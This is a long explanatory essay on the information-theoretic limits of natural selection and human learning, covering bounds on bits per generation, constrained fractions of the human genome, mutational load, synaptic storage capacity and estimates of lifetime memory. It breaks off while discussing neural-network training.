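Here Δ*D* is the number of bits by which the whole population's state moves further from chance in one generation, and *N* is the population size. The factor *k* is the number of parents that selection chooses for each child, which is one in an asexual population and two when selection acts on both mothers and fathers.

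*C* is their measure of the cost of selection. In a population with several genotypes, it is

*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*,

where *x* is a genotype's share of the population, *w* is its relative fitness (its expected number of offspring divided by the population average), and the sum runs over all the genotypes. If half of the population cannot breed and the other half breeds equally well, the breeders have a relative fitness of 2 and *C* is one. If selection stops only 2% from breeding, *C* is about 0.03. If everyone breeds, but half of the population has 10% more offspring than average and the other half 10% fewer, *C* is about 0.007. Because a population can go through many possible states, the bound uses the average of *C* over them.

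The proof treats selection as a bias in the choice of parents. Filling the next generation takes *k* × *N* choices of a parent, and *C* is how far each choice departs from chance, in bits. The next generation as a whole can depart from chance by at most the sum of these biases, and the information in the final population cannot exceed their total over all generations. Over the long run, the same limit applies to individual genotypes and to visible traits.

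MacKay's model stays well below this bound. Half of the young die in every generation, so *C* is one. With 1,000 animals and two parents per child, the bound allows 2,000 bits per generation, while the model averages about 40.

### Strong and weak selection

The population size *N* appears in the formula because many slightly biased choices can together greatly affect the outcome. Whether they do depends on how strong selection is.

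In the earlier example, a new allele has a single copy among 100 organisms, and certain fixation is worth 6.6 bits. If the organisms are asexual, selection can make fixation certain by letting only the carrier reproduce. The carrier's relative fitness is then 100, so the cost *C* is log₂ 100, or 6.6, and the allele reaches fixation in one generation. The population gains one bit per unit of cost.

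The bound would have allowed 100 times as much, because selection biased all 100 choices of parent by 6.6 bits each. Most of that selection went into making the allele take over in one generation, which essentially never happens under drift alone. The final population records only that the allele took over, which takes 6.6 bits however quickly it happened.

If the same allele has an advantage of only 0.1%, drift still almost entirely determines its fate, and its chance of fixation rises from 1% to about 1.1%. Selection adds only about 0.00007 bits. But the total cost, added up until the allele is either fixed or lost, is about a hundredth of that, so the population gains roughly 100 bits per unit of cost, the maximum the bound allows with *N* = 100. The allele takes a path that drift could easily have produced, and selection only slightly changes the odds that it ends in fixation.

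Hledík and colleagues say this is why Kimura and Worden earlier found much lower limits. Like Haldane's, those derivations left out drift, so they apply only to strong selection, which achieves one bit per unit of cost, while weak selection can achieve up to *N* bits.

A tiny fraction of a bit at one site is useless by itself, so weak selection matters only when it acts on a great many sites at once. Many traits depend on that many sites. *The “New Synthesis”* recounts how the geneticist Alan Robertson showed that the total change selection can make in such a trait is at most the change in the first generation multiplied by twice the effective population size. The effective size is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. If a herd with an effective size of 500 gains one gram in the first generation, it can eventually gain up to a kilogram. Robertson traced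 this limit to slight biases in the odds of fixation at the underlying sites, and his argument also holds when genes interact.

How much adaptation comes from such sites is uncertain. Barton reviewed the evidence on the strength of selection and concluded that most of the variation in fitness may come from alleles under strong selection, while a substantial amount of adaptation may come from alleles for which selection is about as weak as drift. If so, most selection in a species acts on strongly selected alleles, where gaining the same amount of information takes more variation in fitness.

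### 600 bits per generation

To illustrate how much the bound could allow in humans, Hledík and colleagues took an effective population size of 10,000, two selected parents per child and a cost of 0.03. The maximum is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation.

After a million generations this would come to 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity of 6 billion. Strong selection that removed the same small share of the population would add about 0.03 bits per generation, or 30,000 bits in a million generations, which is 20,000 times less.

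They say the fast case is "unlikely to have happened". Some selection was probably strong, and therefore less efficient at adding information. Selection may also have changed direction. For example, an island might become wetter for a thousand years and then dry out, so that later generations lose what earlier ones gained. The bound counts the selection in both directions, but the genome retains little information from either.

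Selection at one site can also interfere with selection at another. In a finite population, a good allele may by chance occur mostly in animals with bad alleles at other sites, and decline with them. Recombination breaks up these associations, but very strong selection can remove useful variation before recombination can separate it from the bad alleles.

Some selection also goes toward countering mutation. In another of their simulations, a population of 100 started at random and then came under steady selection. With a mutation rate of one in 10,000, information built up over a time on the order of 10,000 generations and then levelled off. Selection continued at the same strength, but it only replaced the information that mutation destroyed.

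The 600 bits are thus a ceiling under favourable conditions, not an estimate of what human ancestors gained. The calculation does show that the one-bit limit isn't a general law of selection, because a sexual population with many weakly selected sites can exceed it without an unusual number of deaths.

### When every site matters but little has changed

Weak selection may write information thinly over a whole genome. Counting two bits for each site now under purifying selection can give a badly wrong total when sites interact strongly, as Peck and Waxman (2025) explain in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* A site is under purifying selection when mutations there tend to lower fitness and selection tends to remove them.

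They use the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s. In a typical version, every member of an asexual population starts with the same random genotype. Mutations occur one at a time. Harmful ones disappear and beneficial ones spread to everyone, until the population reaches a genotype that no single mutation can improve. This is a local peak, like the top of a hill that may have higher hills around it.

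Suppose a genome of 5 million nucleotides, about the size of a bacterium's, starts as a random sequence. If the sites do not interact, each has one best nucleotide. About three quarters of the starting nucleotides are wrong, so selection replaces about 3.75 million of them, and the population ends with the best genotype. Selection has then written two bits per site, or 10 million bits in all.

At the other extreme, every site interacts with every other, so changing one letter alters the effect of a change anywhere else. Each genotype's fitness is in effect a random number, unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours, the genotypes that differ from it by one letter. A genome with *L* sites has 3*L* neighbours, here 15 million. Each beneficial mutation reduces the share of fitter neighbours by a factor of about 2.7 on average. After roughly ln(3*L* − 1) mutations, no fitter neighbour is left.

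For 5 million sites that is about 17 mutations, and the rest of the sequence is as random as it was at the start. Yet because the population is on a peak, a mutation at any site lowers fitness, so purifying selection acts on the entire genome. Counting the sites under selection would again give 10 million bits.

The departure from chance is tiny by comparison, about 24 bits, because roughly one genotype in 15 million is a local peak. If the same history ran again from another random genotype, the population would reach a different peak and end with an almost entirely different sequence. Peck and Waxman conclude that an individual's genome in this case tells us little beyond approximately where the population started. They add that this would generally still be true in an infinite population, where every possible combination of mutations occurs in every generation.

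Real genomes lie somewhere between these extremes. The monkeyflower results would be impossible if every allele's effect were random in each new background, so complete interaction does not realistically describe whole organisms. But Worden's point about folding does apply within a single protein, where neighbouring sites can depend heavily on each other, and selection may preserve many letters that did not originally spread by selection.

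## How much has selection written into the human genome?

The human genome can hold 6 billion bits, but the limits on the write rate show only how fast selection could fill that space. To estimate how much selection has filled, biologists look for DNA that it protects from change. They also ask how precisely selection specifies each protected letter and whether it can preserve all this information despite mutation.

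### The protected share

Harmful mutations tend to disappear, so DNA that matters for survival changes more slowly than DNA that doesn't. Stretches that differ unusually little between two species' genomes are probably those that selection has protected since the species last shared an ancestor. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) looked for places where one species had gained or lost letters of DNA. These gains and losses occur at random in DNA that selection ignores, so the researchers could calculate how often long stretches without any should occur. Pairs of mammal genomes have many more of these stretches than predicted, and the researchers used the excess to estimate how much DNA is constrained by selection.

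Humans and horses share about 111 million base pairs of constrained sequence by this measure, while humans and mice, whose genomes have diverged further, share about 69 million. The amount falls with divergence because DNA gains and loses functions, so a stretch that regulates a gene in one lineage may do nothing in another. Rands and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens and, by extrapolating to the present, concluded that selection now constrains 8.2% of the human genome, or about 253 million base pairs, give or take about one percentage point. Only 2.2% has stayed constrained in both humans and mice since their lineages separated.

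A larger comparison, *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (2023), aligned the genomes of 240 species and found at least 332 million constrained bases, about 10.7% of the human genome. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives the same 332 million as 11.6% because it divides by a smaller genome length. Ponting, who also worked on the 2014 estimate, points out that the newer method ignored known differences in mutation rate along the genome. The method could also pinpoint only a third of the constrained bases individually.

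For counting bits, 8% to 12% is a better guide than the 80% reported by ENCODE, a project that mapped biochemical activity across the human genome. Activity in a stretch of DNA doesn't show that its exact sequence matters. Ponting notes that 88% of the 15.6 million places where gene-regulating proteins attach to human DNA showed no sign of protection by selection.

### Fewer than two bits per letter

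At two bits per base pair, 253 million base pairs hold about 506 million bits, or 63 megabytes. Peck and Waxman's naive count is 49 megabytes if 7% of the genome is constrained, enough for the text of about 80 books. Both numbers are probably too high, because a constrained site can often work with more than one letter.

Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters called codons. The 64 possible codons specify only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal, so many codons are interchangeable. A commenter under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* calculated that a codon can therefore specify at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, instead of 6. Hledík and colleagues note that the proteins that regulate genes also tolerate some variation in the sequence and position of their binding sites.

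The method Rands and colleagues used also counts letters that could be swapped for others without harm. Inserting one letter into a gene changes how every codon after it is read, so selection removes the insertion even where swapping a nearby letter would be harmless.

Suppose that 40% of mutations at functional sites are harmful, a figure that *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) takes from the biologist Dan Graur. A letter can change into three others, so on average 1.2 of the three changes are harmful. If selection rules these out completely, and sites don't interact, each site carries between 0.5 and 0.8 bits on average, depending on how evenly the harmful mutations are spread. The 253 million constrained sites would then hold 130 to 200 million bits, or 17 to 25 megabytes. Interactions between sites could lower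 this further, since selection may preserve a letter that got there by chance.

The other 92% of the genome may also contain information from selection. Hledík and colleagues suggest that regions without detectable selection could together contain a considerable amount of information about traits that depend on many sites. As an illustration, suppose that selection made the better of two letters 55% likely, instead of 50%, at each of the remaining 2.8 billion sites. Each site would gain only 0.007 bits, far too little for it to be detected as constrained, but together they would hold about 20 million bits.

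### One mutation, one death

Selection has to continue just to preserve these bits. Human DNA acquires about 1.2 mutations per 100 million letters each generation, so a child, with 6.4 billion letters in two copies of the genome, has nearly 80 new ones. Most do no harm, but without selection, mutations would gradually randomise the sequence.

The usual rule for estimating how much selection it takes to maintain a genome is "one mutation, one death". When the number of harmful mutations in a population is steady, selection must remove them as fast as copying errors create them. A mutation that kills an embryo disappears at once. One that raises the risk of death by 0.01% may spread to 10,000 people before it kills one of them. Either way, removing the mutation takes about one death, so an unimportant letter takes as much selection to maintain as an important one.

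Yudkowsky used this principle to calculate the maximum amount of useful DNA in a human. He assumed that selection supplies about one bit per generation in mammals and that the error rate is about one in 100 million letters. From this he concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter. He thought that evolution had reached this limit within 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and that in the 600 million years since then it had mostly replaced old adaptations with new ones.

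He then wrote a short program to check the argument, using the same rule as MacKay's model, in which the fitter half of the young survive. The simulated population could support more information than he had calculated. Wei Dai, a reader of the essay, rewrote the program and found that the amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled it. By that relationship, the entire human genome could be meaningful.

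The LessWrong wiki page explains the mistake. Each mutation may take one death to remove, but one death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry more than average. If the worse half die, as in MacKay's model, the average number of harmful mutations falls by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.8√*n* if the average is *n*. With 3 billion sites and Yudkowsky's error rate, a genome picks up 30 new mutations per generation. Selection removes that many once animals carry about 1,400, which is less than one site in two million.

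That result requires random mating and the death of exactly the least fit half in every generation, and selection in nature is much less precise. According to the wiki page, though, a failed proof of the 25-megabyte limit is not evidence that the genome contains more. The rough count of 17 to 25 megabytes from constrained sites would fit within that limit.

### Can humans afford the mutations?

Graur used a related argument from human fertility to conclude that the functional share of the genome is probably 10% to 15%, and at most 25%, according to the University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*. If a child has *U* new harmful mutations on average, and each lowers fitness independently, then the average person has e⁻ᵁ times the fitness of someone with no harmful mutations. For the population to hold steady, a mutation-free person would need eᵁ times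 the average number of surviving children. Graur judged from historical data that this factor could not exceed 1.8, which limits *U* to about 0.6.

At the mutation rates that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues consider plausible, that limit allows only about 2% of the genome to be functional. Comparisons between species show that at least three times as much is functional, so the argument puts the limit too low.

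Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that the mutation-free person does not exist. If 5% of the genome is functional and one copy of a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 0.5%, the average person carries about 320 such mutations. The chance of carrying none is e⁻³²⁰, and even the person with the fewest among a billion would carry about 230. They therefore compare against the fittest person likely to exist, as Ewens, one of the three authors, did for Haldane's argument in 1970.

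| Functional share of the genome | Fitness of a mutation-free person, relative to the average | Fitness of the fittest of a billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.95 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.88 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 79 trillion | 7.39 |

The right-hand column depends on how harmful each mutation is. If each were ten times less harmful, the last entry would fall from 7.39 to 1.88. The calculation also assumes that people mate at random and that the effects of mutations multiply. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on how much of the genome is functional, and say the low estimates may well be right. They find that the burden of mutations does not strictly limit the functional share, so the evidence has to come from comparing genomes.

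### Cheaper upkeep under weak selection

Hledík and colleagues calculated how many bits selection can maintain for a given amount of reproductive failure, counted as one unit when half of a population fails to breed. If selection is strong and removes every harmful mutation as soon as it arises, it maintains about 0.69/*μ* bits per unit, where *μ* is the mutation rate per site. At one error in 100 million letters, that is 69 million bits, not far from Yudkowsky's 100 million letters, which was in effect the limit for strong selection.

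Weak selection, which only biases genetic drift, can maintain up to about *N*/*μ* bits per unit of cost, where *N* is the population size. For a population of 10,000, the formula gives about a trillion bits, more than a hundred times what the genome can hold.

In their simulation, selection held a trait 88 bits away from chance at close to this efficiency. The cost was only 0.0012, so selection maintained about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, compared with about 1,400 for strong selection at the same mutation rate. At costs of about 0.1 or more, selection on some sites interfered with selection on others, and efficiency fell. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost they tried.

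The theory therefore allows far more information than anyone has found in the human genome. Hledík and colleagues caution that some human sites are probably under strong selection, where each bit of information takes more selection to maintain, and that neighbouring sites tend to be inherited together. They say more work is needed to estimate how much information any real genome contains.

### Since the split from chimpanzees

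The differences between humans and chimpanzees give a rough ceiling on how much selection has recently written into the human genome. About 15 million fixed single-letter changes, half of the total difference, arose on the human line. Constrained DNA changes more slowly than the rest, so at most about 8.2% of those changes, or 1.2 million, should lie in sequence that is now constrained. If selection had chosen every one of them, at two bits each, it would have written about 2.5 million bits, or 5 bits per generation over the 500,000 generations that Nelson allows.

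The true number of changes fixed by selection is probably far smaller, since drift can also fix changes in constrained DNA. According to *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise* (2024), earlier work had found that new beneficial mutations rarely swept to fixation during human evolution. However, the ceiling leaves out inserted, deleted and duplicated DNA, as well as small frequency shifts at sites where nothing became fixed. The figure of two bits per change also assumes the long-run baseline for chance. Measured against the chance that a single copy drifts to fixation in a population of 10,000, each change could count for about 14 bits.

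DNA comes under constraint much faster than selection could have written it. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes has appeared or disappeared in about 130 million years. This sequence totals about 220 million base pairs, so roughly 1.2 letters become constrained each year, or 30 per 25-year generation, and a similar number lose their constraint. But only two or three letters per generation have changed in the constrained part of the human genome since the split. Most newly constrained letters must therefore have been in place before selection began to protect them, as happens when a mutation elsewhere gives an existing stretch of DNA a use.

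### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA lets researchers follow allele frequencies through time, instead of inferring past selection from the DNA of living people. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study, with nearly 16,000 ancient genomes. It found that selection had acted on hundreds of genes in West Eurasian populations over the last 10,000 years, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. More than half of these genes have known links to disease risk or other traits today, but it is unclear what made most of them useful in prehistory.

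Selection is hard to distinguish from migration, because newcomers bring different alleles and can change frequencies abruptly. The researchers looked for alleles whose frequency kept moving in the same direction over thousands of years, after accounting for migration. The 2024 version of the study used DNA from 8,433 people who lived in the past 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. It found 347 independent places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99%, about ten times as many as previous studies had found. According to the blog Trendflows (2026), the count in the final paper is 479.

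We can convert such changes to bits by using an allele's starting frequency as the baseline, because under drift alone a random genome is as likely to carry the allele at the end as at the start. One allele in the study rose from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years. If it began at 1%, selection contributed about 0.6 bits at that place in the genome. A rise from 20% to 30% contributes only 0.04 bits.

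Suppose that all 347 alleles made the smaller shift. Together they would have gained 14 bits in 10,000 years, or 0.035 bits per generation. If all of them had moved as far as the fast-rising allele, the total would be about 215 bits, or 0.5 per generation. Using 479 alleles instead of 347 would raise both rates by about 40%. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- A generation lasts 25 years, so 10,000 years contain 400 generations.
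- Selection caused the whole of each shift, and the 347 places changed independently.
- The typical shift lies between the two examples. This matters most, as the 15-fold range shows.
- The count covers an individual's DNA, and the information in the state of the whole population could be larger.

The method also misses weak selection. If selection had raised a variant's frequency from 50% to 51% at each of 100,000 other sites, it would have added another 29 bits, twice the lower estimate. Testing sites one at a time could not reliably detect those shifts, because in a population with an effective size of 10,000, drift alone would typically change each frequency by about seven percentage points in that time. On the other hand, farming changed diets and diseases, so selection may have been faster in these millennia than in most of human evolution.

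### New design in the human brain

Worden used his speed limit to estimate how much of the human brain's design is new. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and those eyes would have been useless without a brain to process their signals. He therefore allowed about 100 million generations for the evolution of animal brains. If all traits together gain at most about one bit per generation, and the brain gets a tenth of that (a share he chose only for illustration), the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

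The human brain's rapid growth took place in the last 2 million years, less than 1% of that time. Worden allows a few bits per generation for all traits in that period, and infers that new design makes up at most a few percent of the human brain. He says that we share about 99% of our brain design with other primates, and that our larger brains consist mainly of more circuits, with few new kinds.

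Worden's arithmetic errs on the side of too much new design. Two million years is about 80,000 generations of 25 years, although he writes 10,000. Three bits per generation, all devoted to the brain, would add 240,000 bits, or 2.4% of his 10 million. His long-run rate of a tenth of a bit would add only 8,000 bits, which is less than 0.1%.

The one-bit limit fails as a general law, but if it was too low by the same factor throughout, the estimated percentage is unchanged, because old and new design would both increase by that factor. The inference still assumes that human ancestors gained brain design at no more than a few times the usual rate, and that old design accumulated instead of being replaced. If brains reached a ceiling long ago, as Yudkowsky thought genomes had, the total would be smaller than the sum of all past gains and the recent share would be larger.

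Genome comparisons offer a partial check that counts recent changes without using the speed limit. At the average pace since the split from chimpanzees, the human line fixed roughly 2.4 million single-letter changes in the last 2 million years, and at most about 200,000 of them lie in constrained sequence. At two bits each, those 200,000 changes hold at most about 400,000 bits. That is at most 0.3% of the 130 to 200 million bits estimated for all constrained sites. Even if every change served the brain, it is at most 4% of Worden's 10 million bits for the brain.

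Worden takes his result to mean that language must rest mostly on abilities that other primates already had. He rejects a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and others that the core of grammar, an operation that combines two elements into one, appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. If the operation took 24 bits of new design, he calculates, the chance that one person among 10,000 would have it by luck was about one in 2,000. He says we can safely dismiss events with a probability below one in a billion, but this one is far more likely than that. If each generation had a separate one-in-2,000 chance, as his calculation implies, the operation would more likely than not have appeared within 2,000 generations, or about 50,000 years. The low write rate counts against large amounts of new brain design, but it does not rule out a small change with large effects.

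## How much does a brain learn in a lifetime?

Experience strengthens some synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to one another, and weakens others. Neuroscientists generally think that memories consist largely of these changes. Estimates of how much a person learns in a lifetime range from about ten million bits to several hundred trillion. Most of that spread arises because some estimates count the information synapses could store, while others count what the senses deliver, what people can act on, or what they still remember later.

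### How much the synapses could hold

The usual estimate of the brain's storage capacity multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits each can store. Synapse strengths vary continuously, so the number of bits depends on how precisely the brain sets each strength. If it cannot set a strength to within 50%, two strengths that differ by 10% don't record different experiences.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely experience sets a synapse's strength by comparing synapses with a shared history. A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

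The team studied the hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form new memories of facts. From electron microscope images of thin slices of an adult rat's brain, they reconstructed a block of tissue measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. It held 287 complete spines, the small knobs on dendrites where these synapses sit. A spine with a larger head has a stronger synapse. With images from two more rats, they compared 17 pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite. Head volume typically varied by 8.3% of the average within these pairs, and by 39% between synapses that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites.

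They then counted the strengths that this precision can keep apart:

1. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
2. Researchers who study perception often treat two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer can tell which is which 69% of the time. With 8.3% variation, each size must be about 17% larger than the one before.
3. Getting from 1 to 60 in steps of 17% takes ln 60 / ln 1.17, or about 26 steps, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

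The 69% is a convention. A threshold of 76% would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

The same group later reanalysed the first rat's data in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024), using a method that needs no such threshold. They needed 24 bins to sort 288 spine heads so that any two heads in a bin differed by no more than a typical pair does. If every bin were equally full, a synapse would store 4.59 bits, but some sizes were more common than others, which reduced the figure to 4.1. They concluded that the 2015 method tended to overestimate the number of sizes because it assumed that spines filled the whole range without gaps. It was also sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large spine from an older data set would have raised the old count from 26 to 39, but the new count only from 24 to 25. Both methods still depend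 on a small number of pairs, and the 24 has a standard error of 5.4.

Synapses elsewhere may store less. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, a later study of a neighbouring part of the rat hippocampus, found only 2 bits per synapse. After bursts of electrical stimulation strengthened the synapses, the figure rose to 3 bits within half an hour and was 2.7 bits after two hours.

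Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated the human brain's storage capacity by multiplying about 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits each. The result is 500 trillion bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round down to 50. At 2 bits per synapse, the total would be 200 trillion bits. The number of synapses is also uncertain, and published counts vary widely (Nowinski, 2024, *On human nanoscale synaptome*).

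Zheng and Meister call their own total a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach such a bound, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains that new memories also damage old ones, because when a synapse has only a limited number of strengths, each change erases part of what earlier changes recorded.

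### What the senses deliver

Light-sensitive cells called cones handle most daytime vision. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Circuits in the retina then compress the signal. The optic nerve from each eye has about a million fibres, and a strong stimulus can make each one fire about 50 times a second. At 2 bits per firing, the nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second.

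*The restless brain* gives very different figures for the same pathway, with about 10 billion bits per second reaching the retina, a million leaving it through the optic nerve, and 10,000 arriving at the input layer of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes images in detail. Zheng and Meister's estimate for the optic nerve is 100 times higher, partly because they calculated what the nerve could carry when strongly driven.

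Both figures are too large to measure memory. A person who lives 70 years and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds. In that time, one optic nerve would deliver between 1.5 and 150 quadrillion bits, at least three times what all the brain's synapses could hold, even on the generous count. The brain must therefore discard most of what the eyes send.

### Ten bits per second

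Zheng and Meister's main claim is that little of this flow affects what people do. They looked for tasks with a clear standard of success, counted the possible outcomes, and divided the number of bits needed to pick the right one by the time people took.

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist handles about ten bits per second. The same calculation can be done for memory contests, which involve little movement. In one event, contestants study a shuffled deck of cards and start recalling its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so each order holds about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder learned one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about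 5 bits per second.

Estimates for the full set of tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister give 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, so ten is only a rough average. Some of the differences come from the counting method. Zheng and Meister put listening to English at 13 bits per second, assuming one bit per character, as they did for typing. The 39 for speech comes from a separate study of 17 languages, which probably allowed for less of the predictability that context provides.

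Critics have focused on what this measure leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a commentary on devices that connect brains to computers, explains that the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, object that such tasks capture deliberate choices and miss the processing that controls the body. A person who trips and recovers, for example, uses a great deal of sensory information in a fraction of a second without making a deliberate choice.

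Zheng and Meister anticipated a related objection, that the brain might absorb far more than people can consciously report. In reply, they analysed an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. Edges in a normal environment can point in any direction across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only about 40 degrees of that range. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The change affected many synapses, but one rule could describe it because the same statistics held everywhere the kittens looked.

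This reply works for statistics that are the same across the whole field of view, but it barely addresses learning things that differ from case to case, such as thousands of faces. People can often recognise a face without being able to describe it, so what they can report is a poor measure of how much they have stored.

The ten bits per second measure how fast people use information, not how much they learn over a lifetime. A typist uses every character of a manuscript and may remember none of it the next day. If people kept everything they used at that rate, they would retain 15 billion bits over 1.5 billion waking seconds, so the real total for anything learned through tasks like these should be lower.

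### What people still remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated retention directly in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He analysed his own and others' experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or music, and then took tests after delays of minutes to days. Many of the tests offered a choice of answers, so even a faint memory could raise the score. The scores of people who had never seen the material gave a baseline for guessing.

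We can convert such scores into bits with the formula Watkins applied to fruit flies. Suppose people who haven't read an article answer a two-choice question correctly half the time, and readers answer it correctly 75% of the time. The readers then retain 1 − *h*(0.75), or about 0.19 bits per question. If the article contains 1,000 independent details that could be tested this way and takes three minutes to read, readers retain about 190 bits, or about one bit per second of reading.

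Landauer found that people learn roughly one to two bits per second from very different kinds of material. Over 1.5 billion waking seconds, that would add up to 1.5 to 3 billion bits if people forgot nothing. After allowing for forgetting, and comparing the result with a separate estimate of how much people need to know to do what they do, he arrived at around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

This figure assumes that people learn at the same rate throughout life as they do in a short experiment. That probably makes it too high, because volunteers pay attention to new material, while a commuter learns very little from the thousandth drive to work. But the tests cover mainly words, pictures and sounds, and miss much of what people learn in skills such as skiing or playing the violin, which could make it too low. The billion is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

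Landauer's estimate works out to one bit for every 100,000 synapses. He speculated that the surplus of synapses is what lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. Another possibility is that his tests miss most of what the brain stores. The totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the theory that might relate stored information to synapse count is at an early stage. In April 2026, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reported that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and proposed one for a simple kind of model network.

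### What it takes to know a language

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) made a more detailed count for one body of knowledge, in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They asked how many bits an adult English speaker must have learned at each level of the language, and gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each:

| What the speaker knows | Low (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High (bits) |
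|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| The sounds that make up each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What words mean | 554,000 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax (how words combine into sentences) | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,000 | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

The best guess of 12.5 million bits is about 1.5 megabytes, or a little over 1% of Landauer's billion bits. To reach that total in 18 years, a child has to learn an average of nearly 2,000 bits about the language a day.

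Word meanings make up nearly all of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and treated meanings as positions in a space with many dimensions. Learning a word narrows down its position, and this narrowing can be measured in bits, much as Worden measured the narrowing of body weights in a species. The best guess is about 300 bits per word. The low estimate is 14 bits per word, because it assumes that the learner already has all 40,000 meanings and only has to match them to words. Picking one of the 40,000! possible matchings (40,000 × 39,999 × ... × 1) takes about 554,000 bits. The total therefore depends mostly on how much of each meaning a child has to learn from scratch.

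For syntax, they calculated how many bits it takes to pick the correct structures for a set of sentences from all the possible structures. Even the high estimate is small. A small number of bits can still be hard to learn if the evidence for them is indirect, so the estimate doesn't settle the long dispute about whether children inherit a grammar.

Measuring what someone knows can give a very different result from measuring how varied their synapses are. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* estimated that synaptic diversity in part of a rat's hippocampus rose from 5.2 million to 42.1 million bits within ten minutes of training. That gain is about three times the best guess for a person's entire knowledge of English. The researchers suggest that the extra diversity may encode part of the experience, but a rat can't have learned that much about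 one task so quickly, so most of the increase must be something other than knowledge of the task.

### One number or many

Natural selection and learning both depend on feedback, but they get very different amounts from each trial. For selection, the feedback from an animal's life is one number, how many offspring it leaves, and that number reflects its whole genome. If a child with 80 new mutations dies, the death doesn't show which mutation was responsible, or whether any of them was. Selection can favour the right alleles only because many animals carry them in different combinations, and animals with some combinations leave more offspring on average.

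A guessing game shows how much this matters. Suppose you have to find a hidden string of 1,000 binary digits:

- If each guess earns only a pass or a fail, it yields at most one bit, so you need at least 1,000 guesses.
- If each guess earns a score from 0 to 1,000, it yields at most about 10 bits, so you need at least 100.
- If someone marks each digit as right or wrong, you need only one guess, because you can then correct every mistake.

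A population tests many guesses at once, one per animal, which is partly why selection can write more than one bit per generation, though each animal still gets only one score.

Learning often works more like the marked digits. Someone who reaches for a cup and misses can see how far off the hand was and in which direction. Someone listening to a sentence constantly expects certain sounds and hears which expectations were wrong. Psychologists call the difference between what a brain expects and what happens a prediction error. If a prediction has thousands of parts, so does the error, and each part of the error can indicate what to change.

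Computer experiments allow a direct comparison. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained the same small artificial neural network in both ways. Such a network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. The network had to learn which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. One method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the errors, then adjusts all the weights at once. A single network trained this way reliably exceeded 99% accuracy within 2,000 passes through the data.

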